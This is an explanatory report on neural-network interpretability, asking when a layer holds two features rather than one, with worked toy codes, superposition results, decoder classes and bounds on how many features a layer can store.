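# When does a neural network have two concepts and not one? Separable features and the network's own representation

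## What is a network's own concept, and why is the question disputed?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and puts each sum through a simple non-linear function, commonly the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data, so nobody decides in advance what the numbers in the middle layers stand for. Interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards, but the numbers often don't correspond to things people have names for. For example, a single number may rise for pictures of cats and also for pictures of cars. Researchers disagree about whether such a network has two concepts that share storage or one concept for which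 people have no word.

InceptionV1, the network behind much of the early evidence, is an image classifier that sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection that includes about a hundred kinds of dog. For each photograph, a given layer of InceptionV1 produces a list of numbers called the layer's *activation*. We can treat this list as a vector, a point in a space with one axis for each number. A *neuron* is one position in the list, so each neuron corresponds to one axis. A *feature* is a property that has a value for every input. For example, "contains a dog head" might be 0 for a photograph of a teapot and close to 1 for a portrait of a spaniel. Features are defined on inputs, so the network may or may not represent a given feature.

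Many researchers suppose that layers store features by addition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activation as

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

where x₁ is the value of feature 1 on this input and w₁ is its *feature direction*, the vector that goes into the sum when the feature is present. A *decoder* is any rule that runs the other way and computes feature values from the activation. The simplest decoders are weighted sums, and these have a special standing, because a neuron in the next layer also begins with a weighted sum. Whatever a weighted sum can read, the next layer can pick up in one step. A *probe* is a decoder that a researcher trains, say on photographs labelled "dog head" and "no dog head". A probe can succeed even if nothing in the network does the same calculation.

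### Neurons that respond to animals and to cars

*Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a hard-to-interpret neuron in InceptionV1, unit 55 of layer mixed4e. The researchers started from an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels step by step to increase the neuron's value. A single run usually gives only one kind of picture, which can mislead, so they generated several pictures together and favored differences among them. For one neuron, the resulting pictures all showed balls of various kinds, but for unit 55 they showed cats, foxes and cars.

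In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) returned to the same unit and described it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They argue against a hidden common property, such as roundness or shine, because the generated pictures show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. This is good evidence against any shared property that a person would notice, but weaker evidence against one that a person would miss, since people judged the pictures by eye.

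A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is usually called a *polysemantic neuron*. Such neurons are common in language models too. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, a research note on the terminology, cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an older language model. Only 5,203 of these neurons received explanations that captured more than half of the variance in their behaviour. Not all the rest are polysemantic (some may have no describable pattern), but neurons with one clear meaning are the exception in GPT-2.

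InceptionV1 also mixes dogs and cars, the pair at the center of the later dispute. In a layer called mixed4c, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars, using wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. The next layer has no such clean car neuron. Instead, the weights spread the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly detect other things, especially dogs. If training had never produced a way to separate cars from dogs, we would expect the two to be mixed in the earlier layer as well. Olah and colleagues suggest that sharing saves neurons for other tasks, and that a later layer can still retrieve the dog feature as long as dogs and cars do not appear together. They observed the mixing in the weights, but the essay reports no measurement of the retrieval, which they propose to explain why mixing would do no harm.

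### Rotated axes, or too many features

A neuron can respond to two unrelated features for a quite undramatic reason: the feature directions may lie at an angle to the neuron axes. Take a layer of just two neurons, and look at their values before the ReLU removes the negative ones. Let d be the strength of the dog-head feature and c the strength of the car-front feature. Suppose the dog-head direction is (1, 1) and the car-front direction is (1, −1). The activation is then

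(n₁, n₂) = (d + c, d − c).

The first neuron's activation rises for both dog heads and car fronts, so a researcher who inspects it alone will call it polysemantic. But half the sum of the two neurons' activations is exactly d, and half their difference is exactly c, for every photograph, including those that show both a dog and a car. The layer has two dimensions, which is enough for its two features. The feature directions are at right angles, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis.

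In some layers, nothing prevents training from leaving the directions askew like this. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could apply any invertible linear transformation to a set of word embeddings (the vectors by which language models represent words), undo it in the weights that follow, and have a model that behaves identically but has different axes. Layers that apply a ReLU to each neuron separately do favor features that line up with the axes, but the effect may be weak. The research note on polysemanticity observes that when features are rare, mixing two of them causes errors only on the few inputs that contain both, so training may settle on a mixed solution that is good enough.

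The same note has a more interesting case, a network of four neurons trained to multiply two numbers x and y. A product is a difference of squares:

xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²]

and the trained network roughly follows this recipe. A researcher who varies x and y one at a time will find a neuron that fires when either is large, and may report a confused mixture. One could just as well reply that x + y is the natural quantity for this computation and that the researcher started from the wrong list of features. The note gives no demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real network, and its writer expects superposition to cause a substantial part of what researchers see.

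*Superposition* does involve a shortage of room. A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A layer can therefore hold more features than it has neurons if the features' directions overlap a little. This overlap causes interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up a trace of the others. When most features are absent from most inputs, the interference is rare, and a ReLU can remove much of it.

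Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in small networks that had to squeeze five artificial features into two numbers and then rebuild them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. A plane has only two axes, so no rotation can give each of the five features its own. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

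Rotated axes and crowded layers both produce polysemantic neurons, so the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition without mentioning neurons. Under this definition, features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder of a stated kind can recover each of them to a stated accuracy. The second condition excludes cases where the layer has lost the distinction between features. If two features have exactly the same effect on the activation, nothing downstream of it can separate them, and it would be odd to say that the layer stores both.

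A polysemantic neuron does not show that a network has merged two concepts. Unit 55 is one of many units in its layer, and the others may well distinguish cats from cars. People did argue about the harder case, in which the layer as a whole represents more features than it has units.

### The exchange of 2022

The argument arose in an online discussion of a proposal to find better axes by rotating the activations of a small network that recognises handwritten digits, until a change in one rotated coordinate affected as few later numbers as possible. One participant objected that under superposition there would be more features than axes, so no rotation could match them one to one. The reply was that the network would still have units in which it computes, but they would not be the ones people use.

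The participant replied with an example. Suppose dog heads and car fronts never appear together in the training data, and a single unit that responds somewhat to each is enough for the network's task. The participant held that dog heads and car fronts are then "the same thing" for that network. Training has not produced a way to distinguish them because nothing in the data made it useful to do so. The network would fail on pictures in which the two occur together. This report calls this view the one-concept position.

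The two-concept position starts from a different toy case, in which a network squeezes two features through a bottleneck of a single number and then rebuilds both. If it rebuilds them almost perfectly whenever they do not occur together, it can tell them apart, so they are distinct in its ontology, meaning the set of distinctions around which its computation is organised.

The defender of the one-concept position asked how a later layer could distinguish dog heads from car fronts using a single number. If the number simply rises with either "dog-headedness" or "car-frontness", the layer can't distinguish them unless another part of the activation carries that information. But a code can reserve one range of values for dog heads and another for car fronts, and the later layer can respond differently to each range. The defender then stopped describing the two as "the same thing" to networks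 of that kind, and proposed instead that the network has a concept for something people can't describe briefly, roughly "dog head or car front". The other side did not accept that superposition is a sort of confusion, since it may be the right way to store features that seldom occur together.

They also disagreed about what more capable networks would do. The one-concept side expected general systems to need features that combine freely, just as a person can plan to drive a car on the moon even though cars normally stay on roads. The two-concept side doubted that layers would ever be wide enough to make sharing unnecessary, and added that some features cannot occur together. For example, a word that is a noun in a given sentence is not also a verb there, so unusual data would not break a code that relies on the two never occurring together.

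### What people mean by "feature"

The question is disputed partly because the participants had no agreed definition of a feature. Olah and colleagues define a feature, in the loosest sense, as any function that gives a number for each input. That is convenient for posing questions, but it doesn't settle whether a network has one concept or two, because "dog head", "car front" and "dog head or car front" all qualify. Elhage and colleagues also find the definition too loose, because it doesn't distinguish cat and car, which seem to them to be two features, from "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which seem to be mixtures.

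A narrower definition counts only properties that people can understand and name. Under this definition there are two features, because English has a phrase for each, regardless of what happens inside the network. The definition also automatically excludes the possibility that the one-concept side ended up defending. Elhage and colleagues reject it, arguing that AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, might learn an important chemical structure that nobody yet understands, and that this should count as a feature.

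"Toy Models of Superposition" tentatively defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and acknowledges that this is slightly circular. By this definition, dog heads and car fronts are probably two features, and InceptionV1 itself has a clean car neuron in one layer. But the definition depends on what a larger network would do, so someone who thinks that a particular small network has merged the two can accept all of this and reply that the larger network has a distinction that the small one lacks.

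Other researchers use "feature" for whatever a network combines when it builds complicated results out of simpler parts. This definition is close to the claim in *Zoom In* that features are the basic units of networks and that weights connect them into circuits. It fits the dispute best because it concerns the particular network being studied. It is also the hardest to apply, since nobody can list the units without knowing the data and how the trained network computes its results. A shared signal contains two units if later layers send its dog-head part towards the dog categories and its car-front part towards the car categories. It is one unit if every later calculation uses only the combined value, much as x + y is one quantity in the multiplying network.

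With these definitions separated, the exchange looks more like three questions run together than a disagreement about one fact. The first is whether the features can be recovered from the activation. The toy bottleneck and the warning about pictures that contain both a dog and a car bear on this question. The second is whether the network uses the difference between the features. "The same thing" is most naturally read as a claim about this, and an outside probe that recovered the features would not refute it. The third is whether people have a word for what the network represents, and the retreat to "dog head or car front" concerns only this. The answers can differ. Shi and colleagues note that a feature that words describe well need not be one that the network uses. A network can also use a feature that people had no word for. InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to fine texture on one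 side and smooth texture on the other, apparently to help find the edges of objects. Olah and colleagues, who had not expected any such feature, called these neurons "high-low frequency detectors".

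## If two features share one number, can the network still tell them apart?

In small cases we can calculate whether two features are recoverable from an activation, so this is the easiest part of the dispute to settle. The answer depends on how often the features occur, what kind of decoder we allow and how much error we accept.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give a test that makes these choices explicit. For each feature, it compares the decoder's mean squared error with the variance of the feature:

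R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the feature)

A perfect decoder has an R² of 1. A decoder that ignores the activation and always returns the feature's average value has an R² of 0, because its mean squared error equals the variance. Dividing by the variance prevents a decoder from scoring well on a rare feature by always predicting that it is absent. If 1% of photographs contain a dog head, a decoder that always returns 0 is right 99% of the time, but its R² is about −0.01. A set of features meets the *recovery criterion* if a single decoder reaches an R² of at least 1 − ε for every feature in the set, where ε is a tolerance the researcher fixes in advance. The error and the variance are averages over a particular distribution of inputs, so the same features in the same network can meet the criterion on one collection of photographs and fail it on another.

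### Subtracting and adding

Suppose a layer has to store two features, f₁ ("contains a dog head") and f₂ ("contains a car front"), in a single number, h. The features are independent, and each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Two simple ways to encode them are to subtract one from the other or to add them.

| The photograph contains | Difference code, h = f₁ − f₂ | Sum code, h = f₁ + f₂ |
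|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| a dog head only | 1 | 1 |
| a car front only | −1 | 1 |
| both | 0 | 2 |

Shi and colleagues work through the difference code with a decoder that returns ReLU(h) for f₁ and ReLU(−h) for f₂. The decoder is exact on the first three rows. When both features are present, h is 0 and the decoder returns 0 for each, a squared error of 1. This happens with probability p², and the variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so

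R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p / (1 − p).

At p = 0.1 this is about 0.89, and at p = 0.01 it is about 0.99. One number can therefore carry two rare features almost perfectly, as long as the decoder includes a non-linear step like the ReLU (a plain weighted sum does much worse). This also works if each feature has a strength between 0 and 1 when it is present, because the sign of h shows which feature is present and the size of h gives its strength.

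The sum code has a different problem. When h is 1, the photograph contains a dog head or a car front, with equal probability, and nothing in h favors either. The best estimate of f₁ is h/2, which is exact when h is 0 or 2 and wrong by ½ when h is 1. That last case has probability 2p(1 − p), so the mean squared error is p(1 − p)/2 and

R² = 1 − ½ = ½.

The estimate h/2 is the average of f₁ among all inputs with the same h, and no estimate has a lower mean squared error than that average. So no decoder exceeds ½, and making the features rarer doesn't help. But the sum code, a very literal case of the one-concept position, does preserve "dog head or car front" perfectly, since this is true exactly when h is at least 1.

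The ambiguity arises because the two features are added with equal weights. With h = f₁ + 2f₂, the four rows of the table would give 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a decoder could recover both features exactly. This works only if each feature is either 0 or 1. If the features can vary in strength, a dog head and a car front half as strong give the same h.

### The amount of overlap

One might hope to skip the decoder and judge from the feature directions how well a layer separates its features. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the *capacity* that a layer gives to feature i as

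Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. Capacity is 1 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and it falls as other directions overlap with it. The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions, so it is natural to read Cᵢ as the fraction of a dimension that feature i gets.

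Each feature's capacity is 1/(1 + 1) = ½ in both the difference code, where the directions are 1 and −1, and the sum code, where they are 1 and 1. The formula squares every overlap, which removes the sign, the only difference between the two codes. With weights of 1 and 2, the capacities are ⅕ and ⅘, although a decoder can recover both all-or-nothing features exactly.

The capacity formula is still correct, but it measures something narrower than whether the network can tell the two features apart. Scherlis and colleagues show that, for uncorrelated features with mean 0 and variance 1, a feature's capacity equals the squared correlation between the feature and one particular linear reconstruction of it. Capacity therefore measures how well that reconstruction works, but not what a later layer with a ReLU could recover.

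### The code from the 2022 exchange

The code that gave each feature its own range of values encodes two features, X and Y, exactly one of which is present on any input. That feature's strength follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The encoder uses a large number μ, storing Y − μ when Y is present and X + μ when X is present. If the stored number is negative, the decoder adds μ, returns the result as Y and sets X to 0. If it is positive, the decoder subtracts μ, returns the result as X and sets Y to 0.

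Errors occur only when a strength is extreme enough to move the stored number across zero. This would happen on 16% of inputs at μ = 1, but at μ = 4 it happens on only about one in 32,000. If X and Y are equally common, each has an R² of about 0.999 at μ = 4.

However, the encoder adds μ on some inputs and subtracts it on others, so the network must already have determined which feature is present before it computes the shared number. We can make this explicit by letting a be 1 when X is present, and b be 1 when Y is present:

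h = μ(a − b) + (X + Y)

The encoder uses the difference code for presence and the sum code for strength. Adding the strengths loses no information because only one is nonzero at a time, and the large term μ(a − b) shows which one.

The example shows that a later layer can separate two features stored in one number, given that earlier layers have already distinguished them. The simpler codes above also start with the features already distinguished, because f₁ and f₂ arrive as separate inputs. None of these examples shows that a network working from pixels would learn to distinguish dog heads from car fronts.

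### When the features occur together

In the difference code, a photograph with both a dog head and a car front gives the same h as a photograph with neither. This *collision* is worse than an ordinary decoding error because no decoder can undo it. When features vary in strength, the loss is partial. For example, a dog head of strength 0.9 and a car front of strength 0.2 give h = 0.7, which the decoder returns as a weaker dog head and no car.

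If the training photographs never show a dog head and a car front together, the difference code has an R² of exactly 1 on those photographs. With the same encoder and decoder, R² drops to just under 0.5 on photographs in which each feature is still present 1% of the time but half of those with a dog head also show a car front. The network has not changed, so a claim that it can tell dog heads from car fronts is incomplete unless it specifies the data.

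The code from the exchange also fails when both features are present, because the μ terms cancel and h is X + Y, which is usually near zero. The decoder would decode an h of 0.3 as an X of −3.7 and no Y.

Features can collide even when their directions aren't opposite. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features in two dimensions, with directions of length 1 at 120° to one another, which add up to zero. If only feature 1 is present, with strength t, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so recovery is exact. If two features are present with equal strength, the decoder returns each at half strength, which is wrong but still identifies them. If all three are present with equal strength, the activation is zero, the same as when no feature is present. For independent features that are each present 1% of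 the time, all three occur together on one input in a million, so training puts very little pressure on the network to avoid this arrangement.

### What training produced

A researcher can write down any of these codes by hand, so it matters which ones training actually finds. Elhage and colleagues gave their small networks the form

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where x is the list of feature values, the columns of W are the feature directions, b is a list of adjustable constants called biases and x′ is the reconstruction. The loss, which training tries to make small, was the sum over features of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the *importance* of feature i. Each feature was 0 with probability S, its *sparsity*, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1.

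Elhage and colleagues trained networks that had to pass two features through a single number. They varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and how often the features were present from 100% to 1% of the time. For each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The second feature either got no weight, had the number to itself, or shared it with the first in superposition. How sparse the features had to be for superposition to occur depended on their relative importance. The boundaries between these outcomes were mostly sharp, so the researchers called them phase changes. They found similar boundaries with three features in two dimensions.

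To explain the boundaries, they calculated the loss for three choices of weights: W = [1, 0], W = [0, 1] and W = [1, −1]. The last is the difference code, which they call *antipodal*. They did not include the sum code.

In a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, Tom McGrath, a research scientist at DeepMind, solved the expected loss exactly for two features and one number, leaving out the biases. He found an additional phase, which he called the "confused feature" regime, in which both weights are close to 1/√2. It occurs when sparsity is low and both features are important. Elhage and colleagues replied that they hadn't realised this could be a solution without correlated features.

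A short calculation shows why the sum code can win. Suppose both features are equally important, each is present with probability p and there are no biases. The expected losses are then

- p/3 for W = [1, 0], which drops one feature
- p²/3 for the difference code, W = [1, −1]
- p/3 − p²/4 for the sum code, W = [1/√2, 1/√2]

At p = 0.01, the sum code's loss is about a hundred times the difference code's. With these weights, the sum code has the lower loss only when p exceeds 4/7, which means each feature is present on more than 57% of inputs. The features then occur together so often that blurring them on every input gives a lower loss than missing both whenever they coincide.

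The result also depends on the missing biases. With a bias, a network that drops one feature can return that feature's average value instead, which lowers its loss to p/3 − p²/4, the same as the sum code's. I therefore think McGrath's result shows that training can favor a merged feature under some conditions, but not how often it does. He also found settings in which the loss has two separate minima and the better one can be harder for training to reach, so the code a network learns may depend partly on its initial weights.

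### Correlations and wider layers

The one-concept example assumed that dog heads and car fronts never occur together, which favors separation in the toy networks. Elhage and colleagues found that features that never occur together tend to get opposing directions, as in the difference code. Features that always occur together may collapse instead. If the network has room for only one of a pair, it stores their sum and discards their difference.

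Prieto and colleagues concluded that overlap between correlated features can be useful, so the usual account, in which overlap is noise for the ReLU to remove, is incomplete. They trained networks to compress and reconstruct lists of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of text. "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passage, and the networks gave them overlapping directions. The presence of "December" therefore raised the reconstructed value for "Christmas", which helped because "Christmas" was usually there too. Such arrangements were most prominent in narrow layers and in networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In a smaller test with 12 features correlated in a ring, networks with a ReLU arranged the features in a ring when the networks had fewer than six dimensions, and in opposite pairs when they had between six and ten.

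This exposes a weakness in the recovery criterion. If two equally common features have correlation ρ, decoding each one from the sum code as h/2 gives

R² = (1 + ρ)/2.

At a correlation of 0.9 each feature scores 0.95, which many tolerances would accept, because the features agree on many inputs. But when only one is present, h still contains no information about which one. A better test of whether two features can be told apart is whether a decoder can recover their difference, f₁ − f₂. For two equally common all-or-nothing features, the R² of that difference is 0 under the sum code, whatever the correlation, and 1 under the difference code.

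The task also matters. Scherlis and colleagues studied a network that had to output the weighted sum of its features' squares, rather than each feature separately. The loss depends only on the squares of the overlaps, so a sum code and a difference code do equally well. Features share dimensions in this model only if their *kurtosis*, a measure of how prone they are to rare large values, exceeds 3. For features spread evenly around zero when present, this means being present less than 60% of the time. Even then, the most important features may each get their own dimension, and the least important ones none. Scherlis and colleagues also found that replacing the ReLU with another function moves the phase boundaries, both in their own model and in that of Elhage and colleagues.

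Even in larger toy models, some features get no direction at all, so the question of one concept or two doesn't arise for them. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the ReLU toy network on 10,000 features, of which 50 were present on an average input. All the features were equally common and important, yet narrow layers represented some of them well and left the others with directions of almost no length. Dropping a feature adds the same amount to the loss at any width, whereas the interference from keeping it falls as the layer gets wider. Above a critical width, keeping every feature gives a lower loss. That width grows roughly in proportion to the number of features present at once, multiplied by a logarithm. When some features were more common than others, the rare ones were more likely to be missing. Earlier work on very large toy models had assumed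 that every feature gets a direction, but Guo and colleagues show that this is true only when the layer is wide enough.

### How far the two sides disagreed

The defender of the one-concept position was describing the sum code. The other side described a bottleneck that fails only when the features coincide, which matches the difference code. Each side was right about its own code, and much of the argument arose because they treated the two codes as one example.

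Some of the disagreement remains, though, because the one-concept example combines properties of both codes. The predicted failure on photographs containing both a dog and a car fits the difference code, where such photographs look empty. In the sum code, with all-or-nothing features, they are the only non-empty photographs that h identifies unambiguously. And if the features never coincide in training, training should steer a network that must rebuild both of them away from the sum code, because that code produces errors on photographs with just one of the two.

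The one-concept side can fairly reply that a real network may not have to reconstruct both features. If its task requires only "dog head or car front", nothing in the loss favors keeping them apart. Elhage and colleagues trained their toy models to return each feature separately, so those models are weak evidence about this case. The person who proposed the shifted code also knew of no practical network in which anyone had identified it. InceptionV1's labels, though, put dogs and cars in different categories, so a unit that simply added dog heads to car fronts would increase the loss unless other units in the layer distinguished the two.

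## How powerful may the decoder be?

As it stands, the recovery criterion accepts any rule as a decoder. This mattered little in the toy codes, where no rule could undo a collision, but in a large language model it means the criterion rules out almost nothing. If every input produces a different activation, a decoder can work like a lookup table that finds the input behind an activation and returns the value of any feature we ask for.

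### Different prompts, different activations

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this is the normal situation in decoder-only transformers, a common kind of language model that includes GPT-2. (The "decoder" in the name does not refer to decoding features.) Such a model cuts a prompt into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), produces an activation at each token's position, and predicts the next token from the activation at the last position. Their theorem is that the probability that any two different prompts give the same activation at the last position is zero. Mathematicians call a function *injective* if it never sends two different inputs to the same output.

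The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. The initial weights must come from a continuous random distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must also be *real-analytic*, a strong form of smoothness. Common activation functions such as GELU and tanh have this property, but ReLU does not, because it has a corner at zero.

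The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. So if one setting of the weights separates the prompts, randomly drawn weights will also separate them with probability one. If the prompts differ in the last token, the network can pass that token's embedding through. If they differ earlier, an attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, can carry the first differing token to the end. Training can't undo the separation, because gradient descent never maps a region of weights with volume to a set without any.

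Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They compared about 5 billion pairs from 100,000 prompts and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two activations was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last, against a collision threshold of 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model in GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B. They still found no collisions, and rounding the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits didn't create any.

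So for any property of the prompt, such as whether it is sarcastic or whether its number of letters is prime, some decoder has an R² of 1. The theorem even covers a network with random initial weights, so if the criterion allowed any decoder, a network that has learned nothing would count as having every concept.

The theorem doesn't cover InceptionV1, because the network uses ReLUs and takes photographs rather than text. But the same reasoning shows that a tiny change in the weights can break an exact collision. If training gives the difference code weights of 1 and −1.001, a photograph with both features produces −0.001 and one with neither produces 0. An unlimited decoder can use that gap to separate all-or-nothing features, although a little noise would hide it.

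Inverting a network in practice takes more work than one might expect from the theorem. SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers a prompt from the activations at all its positions. Each activation depends only on the tokens up to that position, so SIPIT works from left to right, running the model on candidate tokens until the resulting activation matches the given one. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error, in 28 seconds on average. Trying the candidates in random order took more than an hour. Nikolaou and colleagues left open how to recover a prompt efficiently from the last activation alone.

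Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on the same model, again using the activations at every position. Their method adjusts a made-up embedding until the activation it produces fits the observed one, then chooses a real token. It recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly at moderate settings and 97.5% with a longer search over more candidates. Most failures involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together. On 100 of these prompts, SIPIT made no mistakes and took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 30.6 seconds for their method at its most accurate setting.

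Both methods need the model's weights and run the model repeatedly to check their guesses. As a decoder, each contains the whole network under study plus a search. After recovering the prompt, such a decoder must still determine whether the prompt is sarcastic, and the layer may have contributed nothing to that step.

### Four classes of decoder

We therefore have to say which decoders count. Shi and colleagues distinguish four classes:

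- Linear maps, which compute each feature as a weighted sum of the activation's entries, plus a constant.
- Linear maps followed by a fixed nonlinearity, such as a ReLU on each sum.
- Sparse optimisation, which searches for the simplest combination of features that would produce the activation.
- Any function at all.

Sparse optimisation, the least familiar of these, requires the feature directions in advance. A standard version, *basis pursuit*, finds the feature values that reproduce the observed activation with the smallest sum of absolute values. In the earlier arrangement of three directions at 120°, an activation equal to the first direction could come from feature 1 at strength 1, or from features 2 and 3 at strength −1 each. The sums are 1 and 2, so basis pursuit returns feature 1 alone.

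The choice of decoder class can change whether two features count as separable. In the difference code, no linear map gets an R² above ½, however rare the features are, while a ReLU brings it close to 1. A researcher who tried only linear probes on this code might wrongly conclude that the network had lost the distinction between the features.

### Why interference adds up

In a large layer, we can measure how much the decoder class matters by how wide the layer must be. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how many neurons a layer needs to store m features when at most k are active on any input. They first separate two claims that researchers have often treated as one. *Linear representation* means the layer stores its features by addition. *Linear accessibility* means each feature's value can be recovered as a weighted sum of the activation's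 entries. The sum code represents its features linearly, but they are not linearly accessible.

A feature's direction can also differ from the weights that read it. If the dog-head direction is (1, 0) and the car-front direction is (1, 1), the activation is (d + c, c), where d and c are the values of the two features. The directions are 45 degrees apart, but subtracting the second entry from the first gives exactly d, and the second entry alone is c. The weights that read the dog head are (1, −1), which are perpendicular to the car-front direction, so the car front doesn't interfere with the reading. Garg and colleagues construct layers in which all the feature directions are nearly parallel and a linear map can still read every feature. If the directions and the reading weights must both have lengths close to 1, different features need nearly perpendicular directions.

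Their standard is stricter than R², which averages over inputs. They require the error to stay below ε for every feature on every input with at most k active features, whose values lie between −1 and 1. The widths below are correct up to constant factors that depend on ε.

| Decoder | Width, for any k active features out of m |
|---|---|
| Linear map | k² log m is enough; (k² / log k) · log(m/k) is necessary |
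| Linear map, then a constant and an increasing function | no slower growth |
| Sparse optimisation | k log(m/k) is enough |
| Any function | 1 is enough for all-or-nothing features, with unlimited precision |

The last row follows from giving the features weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which turns the activation into one long binary number. The sparse-optimisation row is a classical result from *compressed sensing*, the study of how to recover signals from few measurements. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the width needed for sparse optimisation, but roughly quadruples the width needed for a linear map. In both cases, a layer can hold exponentially many features relative to its width, provided few are active at once.

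The required number of dimensions grows with the square of k because small errors add up. When a linear map reads feature i, each other active feature adds an error proportional to the overlap between its direction and the weights for i. In the worst case these errors all have the same sign, so each must stay below about ε/k for the total to stay below ε. Randomly chosen directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so making the overlaps k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions. The logarithm is needed because even the largest overlap among all m features must be small enough.

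Choosing better weights doesn't remove the square. In the table of overlaps between all m sets of weights and all m directions, the diagonal entries must be close to 1, but the rank can't exceed d. If the rank is low, the entries off the diagonal can't all be tiny. Garg and colleagues use this to show that, if the layer is too narrow, the weights for some feature overlap noticeably with at least 2k others. At least k of these overlaps share a sign, and an input with exactly those k features active makes the error exceed the tolerance. Adding a constant and applying an increasing function doesn't help, because this preserves the order of the readings. If the result separates "present" from "absent", so does a threshold on the weighted sum. A ReLU can still improve R² a great deal, as in the difference code, but it doesn't remove the growth with k for a linear map.

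Typical inputs require fewer dimensions than the worst case. When the k contributions have random signs, they partly cancel, and their total grows like √k instead of k. In *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, Vompa (2026) used this to prove that for any fixed set of k active features and randomly drawn directions, a width proportional to k log m is enough with high probability. Suppose ten features out of a million are active and we accept an error of ½. The construction of Garg and colleagues then uses about 22,000 dimensions to cover every possible input. Without noise, Vompa's formula gives about 1,500 for a 1% chance of failure. Both widths are proven to be sufficient, but smaller layers may also work.

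The relevant figure depends on the claim. The typical case is enough to support the claim that a network can tell dog heads from car fronts in photographs like its training data. The person who expected general systems to need features that combine freely was asking for something closer to the worst case. Vompa makes a similar point with "Christmas in July", a combination where the usual overlap between Christmas and December doesn't help.

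Vompa's guarantee also assumes random directions, but training produces structured ones. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, examined 40 released matrices of directions, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders trained on language models. Even with the best possible linear readout, the average squared interference was between 0.55% and 20% above the theoretical minimum, while random directions came within 0.05% of it. In all 40, it also took fewer active features than with random directions before at least one feature could not be recovered by any linear map. This second result is about the worst case, and the directions in a learned dictionary may not be the network's own. Still, the formulas for random directions probably make real layers look easier to read linearly than they are.

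### What the next layer could compute

A natural proposal is to count a feature as recoverable if the network's next layer could compute it. This proposal builds on the special standing of weighted sums, which the next layer can compute in one step. Elhage and colleagues attributed this advantage to linear representation, but Garg and colleagues point out that it requires linear accessibility.

The proposal stops researchers from picking a decoder to suit the answer they want, and it rules out lookup tables and repeated searches through the vocabulary. It also fits the idea that a layer has made a distinction only if most of the computation needed to draw it is already done. For example, the pixels of a photograph determine whether it contains a dog, but no single weighted sum of them will detect the dog.

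But limiting the decoder to what the next layer could compute is a less clear rule than it looks. A transformer block adds up the outputs of thousands of neurons, so it can calculate functions that no single neuron can. With any weights and any number of neurons, a single hidden layer can approximate practically any continuous function, so the rule would exclude almost no decoder. We would have to fix the next layer's width, and perhaps its actual weights, and the question would then become what the network does with the feature.

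The next-layer standard may also count too many features. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wide a layer must be for simple threshold neurons to compute "feature i and feature j" for every pair. With random directions, random inputs and k much smaller than m, a width of about 2k log m is enough to get every pair right with high probability. A million features have about 500 billion pairs, and the standard would count each pair as another feature the layer represents. The calculation gives every pair its own neuron, but no real network could have that many neurons. Garg and colleagues likewise note that a next layer with d₂ neurons computes only d₂ weighted sums. It could read any one of an enormous number of features, but not all of them at once.

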